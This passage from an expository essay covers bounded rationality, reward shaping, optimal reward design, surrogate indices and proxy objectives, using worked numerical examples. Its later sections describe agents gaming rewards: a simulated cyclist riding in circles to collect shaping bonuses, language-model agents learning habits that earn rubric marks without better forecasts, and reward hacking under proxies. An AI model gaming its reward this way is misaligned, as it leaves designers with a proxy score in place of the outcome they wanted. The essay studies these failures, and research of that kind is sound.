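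People can often choose between rules by their track records. A hospital can try two admission rules on a thousand patients each and compare the number of recoveries, without predicting what either rule will do for any particular patient. This method does not work for effects too far in the future to measure, or for a utility that no program can evaluate, such as one that depends on whether a button is ever pressed.

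### Good enough

Herbert Simon proposed that agents with limited time and knowledge should satisfice, which means setting an aspiration level and taking the first option that reaches it. Suppose someone is selling a house. Each offer is equally likely to be anywhere from £200,000 to £300,000, she has to accept or refuse it on the spot, and waiting for each offer costs her £2,000. If she holds out for £280,000, she will on average wait for five offers and sell for £290,000, which leaves £280,000 after the costs of waiting. Holding out for £250,000 would leave her with £271,000 on average, and holding out for £295,000 would leave £257,500.

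In this case the best aspiration level is £280,000. One more offer has a one in five chance of beating it, by £10,000 on average, so the expected gain from waiting equals the £2,000 cost of waiting. But the seller can work this out only if she knows the range of offers. Simon's agents can manage without that knowledge by raising their aspiration level when good options are easy to find and lowering it when they are not, though they may not settle on the best level.

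Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, grant that satisficing describes many real people and firms well. Their complaint is that it gives a designer little guidance. Theorists could calculate the best aspiration level for certain problems, but they took the rest of the agent's design as fixed, and a different design might do much better. (Whether an agent that settles for good enough is also safer is a separate matter.)

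### The value of a computation

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good distinguished two kinds of rationality. An agent with type I rationality maximises expected utility as if thinking were free. An agent with type II rationality also takes the costs of deliberation into account. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later applied this idea to individual steps of thought. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice, minus the cost of computing:

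value of a computation = E[utility of the act chosen afterwards] − utility of the act the agent would choose now − cost.

Suppose a chess program estimates two moves at 0.6 and 0.5. It can search further at a cost of 0.02 in lost time. The search has a 0.3 chance of raising the second move's estimate to 0.8, and otherwise the first move stays ahead. The net value of searching is

0.3 × (0.8 − 0.6) − 0.02 = 0.04,

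so the program should search. If the search cost more than 0.06, it should play the first move at once. The gain counts from 0.6 and not from 0.5, because without the search the program would play the first move.

A computation therefore has value only if it might change what the agent does. If a search could only establish whether the second move is worth 0.45 or 0.55, the program would learn something about the position but still play the first move.

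Valuing computations one at a time can also make an agent stop too soon. Suppose instead that the search would move the second estimate to 0.58 or 0.42, with equal probability. Neither exceeds 0.6, so the search on its own has a net value of −0.02. But if the estimate reaches 0.58, another search, with the same 0.02 penalty, would move it to 0.78 or 0.38 with equal probability. This second search has a net value of 0.5 × 0.18 − 0.02 = 0.07. The plan to search once, and again if the first result is 0.58, is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.015. A program that looks only one search ahead would stop before the first search. To avoid this mistake, it has to compare whole sequences of computations, which may far outnumber the moves.

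### The regress

To decide whether to search, the program needed an estimate that the search had a 0.3 chance of raising the second move to 0.8. Making that estimate also takes time. If that time is worth 0.05, the program loses more by making the estimate than the 0.04 that the search was worth. The program could first calculate whether the estimate is worth making, but that would take time too, and so on without end.

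Russell and Subramanian argue that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the problem they are meant to solve. An agent that tries to achieve perfect type II rationality may therefore spend more time choosing computations than it would have spent solving the original problem.

Programmers get around this with shortcuts. One is to work out in advance, from many past searches, how much a given kind of search tends to help, so the program only has to look up a figure. Another is a method that always has an answer ready and improves it as time passes. For instance, many chess programs search one move deep, then two, then three, and play the best move found so far when time runs out. Russell and Subramanian accept that such shortcuts work in practice but see no reason to believe they are the best available.

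### The best program for a machine

Their own proposal is to stop asking which action or which computation is best and to ask which program is best. A machine M can run some set of programs. Each program l, running on M in an environment E, produces a course of events, including whatever happens while the program is still thinking. The designer has a utility function U over courses of events and a probability p(E) for each environment. The value of the program is

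V(l, M) = Σ p(E) · U(the course of events when M runs l in E), summed over all environments E.

A program is bounded-optimal for M if no other program that M can run has a higher value:

l* = argmax V(l, M), over all programs l that M can run.

A chess program that searches every line of play to the end would eventually find the perfect move, but Russell and Subramanian suggest that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It would lose every tournament game on time, so its value is very low. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the highest expected score against a given set of opponents. Some program therefore always meets the standard of bounded optimality, which is not true of perfect rationality.

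Comparing whole programs also ends the regress of computing how long to compute. One program may compute for ten seconds before every move, while another first spends a second deciding how long to compute. The designer compares their average scores, which already reflect the time spent on both kinds of computation. The program does not have to justify its method or contain the utility function U, and the designer may even get better results by giving it a different reward.

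The best program depends on how time affects the reward. Russell and Subramanian describe a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters into bins. Suppose it has three ways of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always arrives after 6 seconds, the machine should use the 5-second method. If it can take as long as it likes but each second reduces the reward by 0.05, the 7-second method is best, with a net value of 0.35. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the first 10 seconds, and the machine gets no reward unless it has an answer before the letter arrives, the 5-second method is best, with an expected reward of 0.25. The 7-second method has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected reward is 0.21.

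Memory limits matter as well as time limits. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent by a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule for updating the state after each action and observation, and a policy that depends only on the current state. After enough steps, such an agent must treat some different histories as the same. The designer's problem is to find the best agent in a given set. This definition doesn't limit how long each step takes, whereas Russell and Subramanian's machine can execute only a limited number of instructions in each time step.

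Memory limits can change how agents should treat each other. Broome's twins, who must each act nicely or nastily, face a prisoner's dilemma. If players with unlimited memory repeat the game a fixed number of times, they betray each other in every round, because betrayal is best in the last round, and therefore in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman, who showed that players with limited memory have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, provided that the number of each player's memory states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

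### Resource rationality

The cognitive scientists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply similar reasoning to human minds and call it resource rationality. A mental shortcut is resource-rational if it has the highest expected utility of all the shortcuts a human brain can carry out, after subtracting the utility lost to the time and effort it takes. Suppose a shopper can judge a used car by its mileage alone, with an expected benefit of 0.75 and a loss of 0.05 from effort, or by weighing twenty features, with an expected benefit of 0.80 and a loss of 0.15. Judging by mileage is better, with a net value of 0.70 rather than 0.65, but an observer who ignored the effort would think the shopper careless.

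Lieder and Griffiths use the idea mainly to explain behaviour. Researchers work out which shortcut would be best given assumptions about the brain's limits, compare it with what people do, and revise the assumptions if the two differ. For example, people who estimate a quantity often start from a number they have just seen and adjust it too little. One would expect this if each adjustment takes effort and improves the estimate less than the one before.

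Resource rationality risks explaining too much. A theorist who sees the behaviour first and then chooses how much time and effort to assume each mental step takes can make almost any habit look optimal, including a bad one. The explanation is convincing only if independent evidence supports those assumptions, such as measurements of how long each step takes. Researchers must also supply the utility function themselves, because they have to decide what a person was trying to achieve before they can call a shortcut a good use of effort.

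### What the designer has to know

Bounded optimality moves the problem of choosing how to think from the agent to the designer, who has to solve it only once. If engineers spend 1,000 hours improving a letter-sorting program and the machine then handles 10 million letters, the design work comes to about a third of a second per letter. But the engineers still have to decide when to stop looking for a better program, and bounded optimality doesn't include a rule for this because it is a criterion for programs, not a procedure for finding them.

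To apply the criterion, the designer needs both the utility function and the probabilities of the environments. Both are easy to get for a program that sorts letters, because a letter is either in the right bin or the wrong one, and last month's post is a good guide to next month's. The designer of a program that allocates aid to poor countries has neither. If the aid's long-term effects are unclear, the designer may have only a credal set, in which case there may be no single best program.

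*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to building agents that are part of the world they act in, explains why a more powerful computer would not remove this difficulty. An agent that is smaller than its environment cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. Designers cannot store one either, so the probabilities p(E) in the formula come from a simplified picture of the world, and a program that is best for that picture may do badly in the real world.

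Designers can do without some of this knowledge. With a faster computer, they don't need to know the deadline, though no similar method replaces knowing which answers are good. Russell and Subramanian build a program that runs the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on, and gives the best answer so far when it receives a signal that time is up. If the deadline comes after t seconds, one of these programs was meant for a deadline between t and 2t, and running the series through the end of that program takes less than 4t seconds. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program therefore always does at least as well as a program built for the actual deadline would have done on the original machine.

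Experience can supply part of that knowledge. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for certain kinds of decision rule, a learning algorithm can use sample cases to build a program that is very probably close to the best. The number of cases it needs grows only polynomially with the accuracy required. But the algorithm has to observe the utility obtained in each case, and future cases must resemble the samples. Russell and Subramanian call the second condition too restrictive, partly because an agent that learns may change what it encounters later. The letter sorter can meet the first condition because someone can check the bins, but the aid program can't, because most of the utility of each sample case lies in the future.

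### How hard the calculations are

Even a designer who knows the environment and the utility function exactly may be unable to compute the best policy. The difficulty depends heavily on how much of the environment's state the agent can observe. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) compared agents that always know the current state with agents that observe only part of it.

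An agent that knows the state can plan backwards. It finds the best action in each state at the last step, uses the results to find the best action at the step before, and so on back to the first step. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 30 steps, this takes about 300 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. The time grows polynomially with the number of states.

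When a doctor treats an illness that she cannot see directly, her next step may depend on the whole series of test results so far. With two possible results per visit and 30 visits, there are about a billion such series, and a complete plan must cover them all. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning under partial observation is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the problem. They conclude that a polynomial-time method is even less likely to exist for it than for NP-complete problems such as the travelling salesperson problem.

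The situation is worse if the process has no last step. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always tell whether a good enough policy exists for such a process when it is partly observed, whichever of the main ways of scoring a policy is used.

Stenseke finds similar obstacles throughout moral decision-making. He begins with a salad bar, where choosing each ingredient that tastes good by itself is quick but may combine ingredients that taste bad together, such as sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple. To be sure of the best salad, one must consider every combination. Thirty ingredients allow more than a billion, which would take 34 years to consider at one per second. Actions combine in the same way, so choosing a plan can be hard even for an agent that can ask an oracle how good the result of any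 plan would be. With four possible actions, each used at most once, the agent must ask about 15 plans, or 64 if order matters. With 20 actions, there are about a million plans, or more than 10¹⁸ if order matters.

Without an oracle, the agent has to work out the probabilities itself. Stenseke cites proofs that calculating probabilities in a network of causes, whether exactly or approximately, is NP-hard in general. The difficulty depends greatly on the network's shape, and the calculation is fast if each event depends only on the one before it. He also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where any unwatched child may get into mischief. Finding the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is PSPACE-hard, and no efficient method can guarantee even a good approximation unless the problem has some special structure.

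Rules again appear to require less computation than utilitarian standards. Stenseke reports that Lindner and colleagues (2020) found that checking whether a plan is morally permissible takes time proportional to the plan's length when the rules concern the acts and goals themselves, but is PSPACE-complete under utilitarian standards.

Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. His case is strong if "perfect" means guaranteed to find the best act in every situation within a reasonable time, although it relies on the widely held but unproven belief that problems of these kinds have no fast solution. The same limits apply to people. But the results concern the worst cases of each problem, and a real hospital or kindergarten may be much easier to manage than those. The results also don't establish how well a fast procedure can do on typical cases. A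 machine that can't guarantee the best act in every situation may still be bounded-optimal.

Finding a bounded-optimal machine is hard too. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* studies the search for the best policy among those with a short description, in a partly observed process with a fixed number of steps. This seems easier than unrestricted planning, but it is still at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Even calculating the exact expected reward of a given small policy is probably intractable.

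A designer can usually settle for an estimate of a program's expected reward. If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, averaging it over 10,000 simulated runs gives an estimate with a typical error of at most 0.005, however complicated the process is. Comparing two programs can therefore be easy even when finding the best one is infeasible, and engineers often improve a program by testing one change at a time. Each test still requires a simulation that resembles the world and a way to score every run.

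## Short-term rewards in place of long-term consequences

An agent that cannot compute every consequence of its actions often ignores those more than a few steps ahead, or gives later rewards very little weight. It can then do serious damage even if its reward function measures exactly what the designer cares about. One remedy is to change the reward so that the agent acts as if it planned further ahead. To do this, the designer needs some estimate of the later consequences that the agent ignores or underweights.

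### A fishery with a correct reward

Suppose an agent manages a fishery, and its reward each year is the number of tonnes it catches. It must commit either to catching 10 tonnes a year forever, which the fish replace by breeding, or to catching all 50 tonnes at once and nothing afterwards.

With a discount factor γ, the sustainable plan is worth

10 + 10γ + 10γ² + … = 10/(1 − γ),

and emptying the stock is worth 50. The two are equal when γ is 0.8. At 0.9 the sustainable plan is worth 100, and at 0.7 it is worth only about 33, so an agent with a discount factor below 0.8 empties the stock. An agent that does not discount, but counts only the first H years, compares 10H with 50. It empties the stock if its horizon is shorter than five years. In neither case has anyone measured the catch wrongly.

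The owner may want a low discount factor. If she sells the 50 tonnes, spends the price of 10 and invests the rest at 25% a year, she can spend the price of another 10 tonnes every year for ever, just as under the sustainable plan. If her investments earn more than 25%, emptying the stock makes her richer, and a γ below 0.8 represents her interests correctly. Where a discount factor is only a convenience for learning, the designer can leave it out when judging the agent. Singh, Lewis and colleagues do this in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated animals learn with a discount factor of 0.99, but the researchers judge each animal by the undiscounted total of food it eats in its lifetime.

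A short horizon can do less harm if it moves forward with the agent. Suppose the agent can reconsider every year and always looks two years ahead. It can empty the stock now for 50, or take 10 now and empty it next year for a total of 60, so it takes 10. It makes the same choice every year, so the fish survive. If the agent's contract instead ends in a fixed year and it counts nothing after that, it fishes sustainably until the last year and then takes everything. An agent that looks only one year ahead compares 50 with 10 and empties the stock immediately.

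### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding steps in the right direction is an obvious way to help a short-sighted agent, but the agent may collect that reward repeatedly instead of reaching the goal. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described an agent trained to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a version with simple numbers. Every step gives a reward of −1, a step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, and reaching the goal earns 100. One step forwards and one step back then earn a total of 1, so an agent that repeats them for long enough collects more than it would by finishing the ride.

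Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Klassen's example has no discounting, so γ is 1. If the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the bonus is 3 for a step forwards and −3 for a step back. Going back and forth therefore earns no net bonus, and the agent still receives the penalty for both steps.

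To see that such a bonus never changes which policy is best, add up the bonuses over H steps, starting in state s₀:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴴ⁻¹[γΦ(s_H) − Φ(s_H₋₁)] = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If γ is less than 1 and the potentials have an upper and a lower limit, the term γᴴΦ(s_H) shrinks to nothing as H grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. (If the task really does stop after a fixed number of steps, the term γᴴΦ(s_H) does not vanish, and the designer has to give every final state the same potential.)

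Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, makes the agent prefer a worse policy in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may be able to use a different bonus safely, but without that knowledge there is no guarantee that the bonus won't lead the agent to a worse policy.

In the fishery, let γ be 0.9, let a full stock have a potential of 100 and let an empty one have a potential of 0. The agent that looks one year ahead now compares

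emptying the stock: 50 + 0.9 × 0 − 100 = −50

fishing sustainably: 10 + 0.9 × 100 − 100 = 0.

So it leaves the fish to breed every year. The designer did not have to get the potential exactly right. Fishing sustainably scores higher whenever 10 + 0.9Φ is more than 50, so Φ only has to be above about 44.4. The true value of a full stock is 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, so an estimate of half that would be enough.

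Guessing Φ too high can cause mistakes in other decisions. Suppose a harbour company offers compensation worth 150 tonnes if the fishery closes for good. The agent should accept, because sustainable fishing is worth only 100. With Φ at 100, closing scores 50 and continuing to fish scores 0, so the agent accepts. With Φ at 200, closing scores −50 and continuing to fish scores −10, so it refuses.

None of these potentials affects an agent that computes the whole future, because the telescoping sum leaves its ranking of policies unchanged. They do affect an agent that looks only H steps ahead, because its sum keeps the term γᴴΦ(s_H), which estimates the value of everything after step H. Sorg, Singh and Lewis show in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* that shaping is therefore equivalent to scoring the positions at the end of a search, as Shannon did in chess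 when he counted pieces and pawns.

Shaping may hide a wrong discount factor, but it can't correct one. If γ is 0.7 and Φ stays at 100, the one-year agent scores −20 for fishing sustainably and −50 for emptying the stock, so it fishes sustainably. An agent that looks all the way ahead scores about −67 for fishing sustainably forever and −50 for emptying the stock, so it empties the stock. A designer who tested only the one-year agent would think the problem was solved until they installed a better planner.

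Shaping also helps agents that learn by trial and error without planning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that such a learner makes the same updates whether it receives shaping rewards or starts with the potentials as its value estimates. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent crosses a grid, receives a reward of −1 per step, and moves as intended 80% of the time. They estimated that it makes about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so a square 8 moves from the goal gets a potential of −8/0.8 = −10. These rough potentials shortened learning considerably.

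Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. But a designer who had that function would know what each situation leads to, and could look one step ahead and tell the agent what to do. Shaping is useful when the designer knows only roughly which situations are promising and the agent can work out the details.

### The optimal reward problem

Shaping preserves the designer's ranking of all policies, including ones that the agent will never find. A designer who is stuck with a particular limited agent might not care about that, and might ask instead which reward makes this agent do best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed the question in terms of evolution, with reproductive success in place of the designer's goal. Written for a designer, the optimal reward is

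R* = argmax E[U(h) | the agent uses reward R], over all rewards R that the designer considers,

where h is the history that results and U is the designer's own score for it. This is bounded optimality with the reward as the only part of the program that the designer may change. If the designer's own reward is among the candidates, the optimal reward can never do worse than it on average.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated animal that lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The animal earns 1 point for each step it is not hungry, and food satisfies it for only one step. Water earns no points, but the animal cannot eat while thirsty, and after drinking it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. The animal lives for 75,000 steps and learns where the food and water are. They tried 3,240 different rewards and counted the points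 the animal earned under each.

The best reward gave a hungry animal −0.05 at each step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Every reward that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst, but if the penalty was too large, the animal spent its time drinking and seldom ate. With unlimited time, the animal could have learned from food alone that water was worth fetching, but the penalty meant it didn't have to.

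In a second experiment the food was in boxes, and the animal had to open a box and eat at the next step, before the food escaped. In one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry animal −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 in any other situation. Animals with this reward function spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, so they could exploit the food as soon as it appeared, whereas animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

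Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied agents' limitations one at a time. Their agent is a bird that hunts for a worm at the ends of three corridors. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird's reward is a weighted mixture of two things, eating and doing something it has not done recently in the same place, and the researchers searched for the best weights.

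When the bird could see the worm, the second ingredient helped if the bird planned an intermediate number of steps ahead. In some cases a bird with the best mixture did as well as one that planned two steps further and was rewarded only for worms. The second ingredient made no difference to a bird that did not plan at all, or to one that planned at least eight steps ahead, which is far enough to reach the worm from anywhere.

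The effect was much larger when the bird could plan any number of steps ahead but could see the worm only when standing on it. With the designer's own reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird that moved at random ate one every 167 steps. One possible reason is that a new worm never appears where the bird has just eaten, so a bird that returns to that spot may wait there forever. The best mixture put much more weight on novelty (0.989) than on eating (0.147), and with it the bird ate a worm about every 13 steps.

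Two further experiments gave the bird a faulty picture of its surroundings. In one, the bird could not tell apart two squares in a dark room in the middle, and in the other, a fan blew it away from the worm. In both experiments, the reward included a penalty for visiting places where the bird's predictions kept failing. The table gives worms eaten per step.

| Limitation | Moving at random | Designer's own reward | Best reward found | Best agent for comparison |
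|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the worm from a distance | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| Dark room | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
| Fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

With the designer's own reward, the bird kept walking in and out of the dark room on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. The penalty for failed predictions made it take the long way round. Rounding the weights to 0.25 for eating, −1 for failed predictions and 0.05 for trying new things gave nearly the same results in both places, which suggests that the reward did not depend on fine tuning to one map. These worlds are tiny, and Sorg and colleagues designed most of them to expose the limitation. They also tried a standard problem they had not designed, in which an agent swings a two-jointed arm upwards. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip helped there too, at every setting except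 the crudest.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from rewards that differ from the designer's own. If so, the case for such rewards weakens as agents improve, and the old rewards may become harmful. Suppose the fishery's owner had paid the one-year agent a bonus of 45 for each year it left the stock full, instead of using a potential. The agent would compare 55 with 50 and fish sustainably, as intended. If the harbour company offered it 300 to close the fishery, it would accept, which is the right choice because continuing to fish is worth only 100. An agent that looks all the way ahead with γ at 0.9 would count the bonus every year, value continued fishing at 550, and reject the offer. With a potential of 100, both agents would have accepted.

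The potential is safer, but Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, points out that designers usually choose shaping rewards without regard to how the agent works, and that for some agents even the best of these rewards falls short. If the agent's only fault is a short horizon, potentials equal to the true values correct it completely. But many planners also estimate values by sampling a few possible futures, which causes errors at every step of the search. If two routes lead from the same start to the same end in the same number of steps, a potential adds the same amount to both, so steering the agent away from a route it tends to misjudge requires a more general kind of reward.

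Finding that reward takes a great deal of computation. If Singh and colleagues' search over 54,000 rewards used 200 simulated lives for each, it took more than 10 million lives, each scored from beginning to end. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) replaced this kind of search with a method that gradually improves the agent's reward while the agent is running. The method still requires the designer's own reward at every step to determine the direction of the next change. Counting worms is easy, but if the outcome that matters is ten years away, neither method can use it until it occurs.

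### Estimating long-term effects from short-term measures

We can calculate that a full stock in the fishery is worth 100, but for most decisions we have to estimate the long-term value from data that may take years to arrive. In 2019 the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index, a way to estimate long-term effects early.

Suppose a city tries out a job-training course and wants to know how it will affect employment over the next ten years. It has two sets of records. The first comes from the trial, and shows who took the course and who was in work a year later. The second covers other people over ten years, and shows both whether they were in work after one year and how much they worked in the whole decade. Write S for the short-term measures and Y for the long-term outcome. From the second set the city estimates the index

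g(s) = E[Y | S = s],

the long-term outcome to expect for someone with short-term measures s. It then averages g over the people who took the course and over those who did not, and the difference is its estimate of the long-term effect.

Suppose people in work after one year go on to work 60% of the decade, and the others work 30%. The course raises the share in work after one year from 40% to 50%. The average index is then 45% with the course (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 30) and 42% without it (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30), so the estimated effect is 3 percentage points.

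The key assumption is that once we know someone's short-term measures, learning whether she took the course tells us nothing more about her long-term outcome. If this holds, g(s) is the right forecast for people with measures s whether they took the course or not, and averaging it over each group gives the right average long-term outcome for that group. The relation between short-term and long-term outcomes must also be the same in both sets of records, which it might not be if, for example, the older set covers a boom and the trial takes place in a recession.

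When the assumption fails, the index can err in either direction. A course that pushes people into the first job available may raise employment after a year, but if those jobs don't last, the index overstates the benefit. A course that teaches a trade may keep people out of work for the first year but help them for the next nine, so the index can make a good course look harmful. Using several measures, such as employment in each quarter and earnings, makes the assumption more plausible because more of the ways a course can work will affect at least one of them.

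Relying on a single short-term measure has failed in medicine. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress them. The drugs reduced irregular heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

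Athey and her co-authors tested their index on a job-training experiment in California for which they had nine years of employment records. Using only the first year and a half, they could accurately estimate the effect on average employment over all nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full records. The index gives a more precise estimate from less information because much of what happens to people in later years, such as illness or the closure of a factory, has nothing to do with the course, and the index leaves out this noise.

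This is good evidence for programmes like that one, where people's work history is a good predictor of their future employment. It is weaker evidence for an agent that uses such an index as its reward, because the city estimated its index from people who weren't trying to raise it. An agent would search for the actions that raise the index most, and might find some that do so without improving the long-term outcome.

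### Rewards for the steps of a long task

Developers of language model agents have a similar problem on a shorter timescale. An agent may take dozens of actions to complete a task, and often the only reward is for success at the end. The usual training methods give the same credit to every action in a successful attempt, including the useless ones. Researchers have therefore tried to score individual actions.

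*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses JEV, a model that answers questions with a choice or a score instead of written text. JEV performs poorly as an agent. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks carried out by typing commands, it completed 42.9% of all tasks, but only 14.7% of those with steps that must come in a certain order. Asked to put a heated mug on a table, it would often put the mug there cold. When it was at the destination with an object that still needed heating, cleaning or cooling, it gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to the step that had to come first. With placement removed from the goal, it gave the necessary step 77.6%. JEV could therefore identify the necessary step, but it favored the immediately available part of the goal, much as the one-year manager of the fishery favored immediate gains.

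Liu and colleagues then used JEV to score the actions of a small language model during training. JEV received each complete attempt without being told the result, and scored every action on whether it had helped to achieve the goal. The training method added these scores to the reward for success. The small model completed 82.9% of the ALFWorld tasks, compared with 72.8% when it trained on success alone. In WebShop, where an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, its success rate rose from 56.8% to 71.4%. It completed 86.8% of the ALFWorld tasks with ordered steps, far more than its teacher. Scoring cost $22 to $30 per training run.

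When JEV judged whether the task would succeed after each action, instead of whether the action helped, the small model completed only 69.3% of the ALFWorld tasks, fewer than with no step scores. A judge that can see the whole attempt will give nearly the same answer about success for every step, because all the steps lead to the same outcome. With this question, JEV gave an average score of 0.63 to actions that achieved part of the goal and 0.58 to actions that changed nothing. When it judged whether the action helped, these averages were 0.66 and 0.30.

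The fall to 69.3% shows that step scores can do harm. The proof by Ng and colleagues doesn't apply to these scores because they are not differences in potential, so the trained model may learn to choose actions that JEV scores highly over ones that finish the task. In ALFWorld and WebShop, any such harm lowers the success rate, which a program can check within minutes.

Forecasters have to wait much longer to find out how they did. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to search the web and estimate the probability of events that might be months away. Even when the result arrives, it is a poor guide to the quality of the forecast. A common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the true probability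 is 0.7. The expected penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 0.7 and 0.22 for a forecast of 0.6. But the actual penalty for the 0.7 forecast is 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so it takes many events to tell which forecaster is better. When Chai and colleagues examined 150 attempts by advanced agents, those with faulty reasoning predicted the result correctly about as often as the rest.

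So they trained their agent without using results. The agent works in segments and ends each one by summarizing its evidence and current probabilities. A second language model then marks the segment on how well the agent searched, how it treated its evidence, how it reasoned, whether its probabilities have a basis, and whether the summary is faithful. The reward is the average mark, between 0 and 1, but a serious fault such as inventing a fact makes the reward −1 regardless of the other marks.

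Chai and colleagues prove that if rewards of this kind are calibrated, they can replace the final result without changing what the agent learns on average, and with less noise. A segment's reward is calibrated if it equals the expected final reward given everything the agent has done so far. In the surrogate index, g(s) has to meet nearly the same condition, and the noise falls for the same reason. The marking scheme does not ensure calibration. The marks reflect what the researchers consider good practice, and the marks for a practice may not match how much it adds to accuracy.

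On 229 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, the average Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 0.192 to 0.151 after this training. A second version, trained on the same rewards with a different learning algorithm, scored 0.176, so the rewards do not account for the whole improvement. On 126 questions from the betting site Polymarket, the first version's score fell from 0.162 to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for human forecasters, but it predicted one fewer result correctly than before. On a third benchmark, FutureX, its accuracy stayed at 81.14%.

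An agent trained in this way can acquire habits that earn good marks without improving its forecasts, and developers could not detect this from the marks alone. Once they have enough results, they can compare the marks with them, just as Athey and her co-authors could compare their index with nine years of employment. They cannot do this for effects that nobody will live to record.

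## How proxy objectives fail under optimisation

The marks for a forecaster's reasoning and the first-year employment figures for a training course are proxy objectives, measurable stand-ins for what the designer wants. An agent that raises a proxy may leave the true objective no better off, or make it worse. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who described a case of it in monetary policy in 1975. Some universities, for example, have rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings. Researchers have since tried to work out when a proxy is safe to optimise, and how much information about the true objective it must contain.

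### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether there is any way at all in which doing better on the proxy could mean doing worse on the true objective. Write J₁(π) for the expected total of the true reward under policy π, and J₂(π) for the expected total of the proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

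J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if no change of policy that raises the proxy lowers the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the robot only chooses which rooms to clean, a proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because a choice that scores higher is never worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which the owner prefers. Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the owner prefers a clean kitchen (3) to a clean attic and bedroom (2.5), while the proxy ranks them the other way.

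Even the first proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin and cleans the attic on heads and nothing on tails. Switching to this policy from always cleaning the kitchen raises the proxy score from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the value to the owner from 1 to 0.5.

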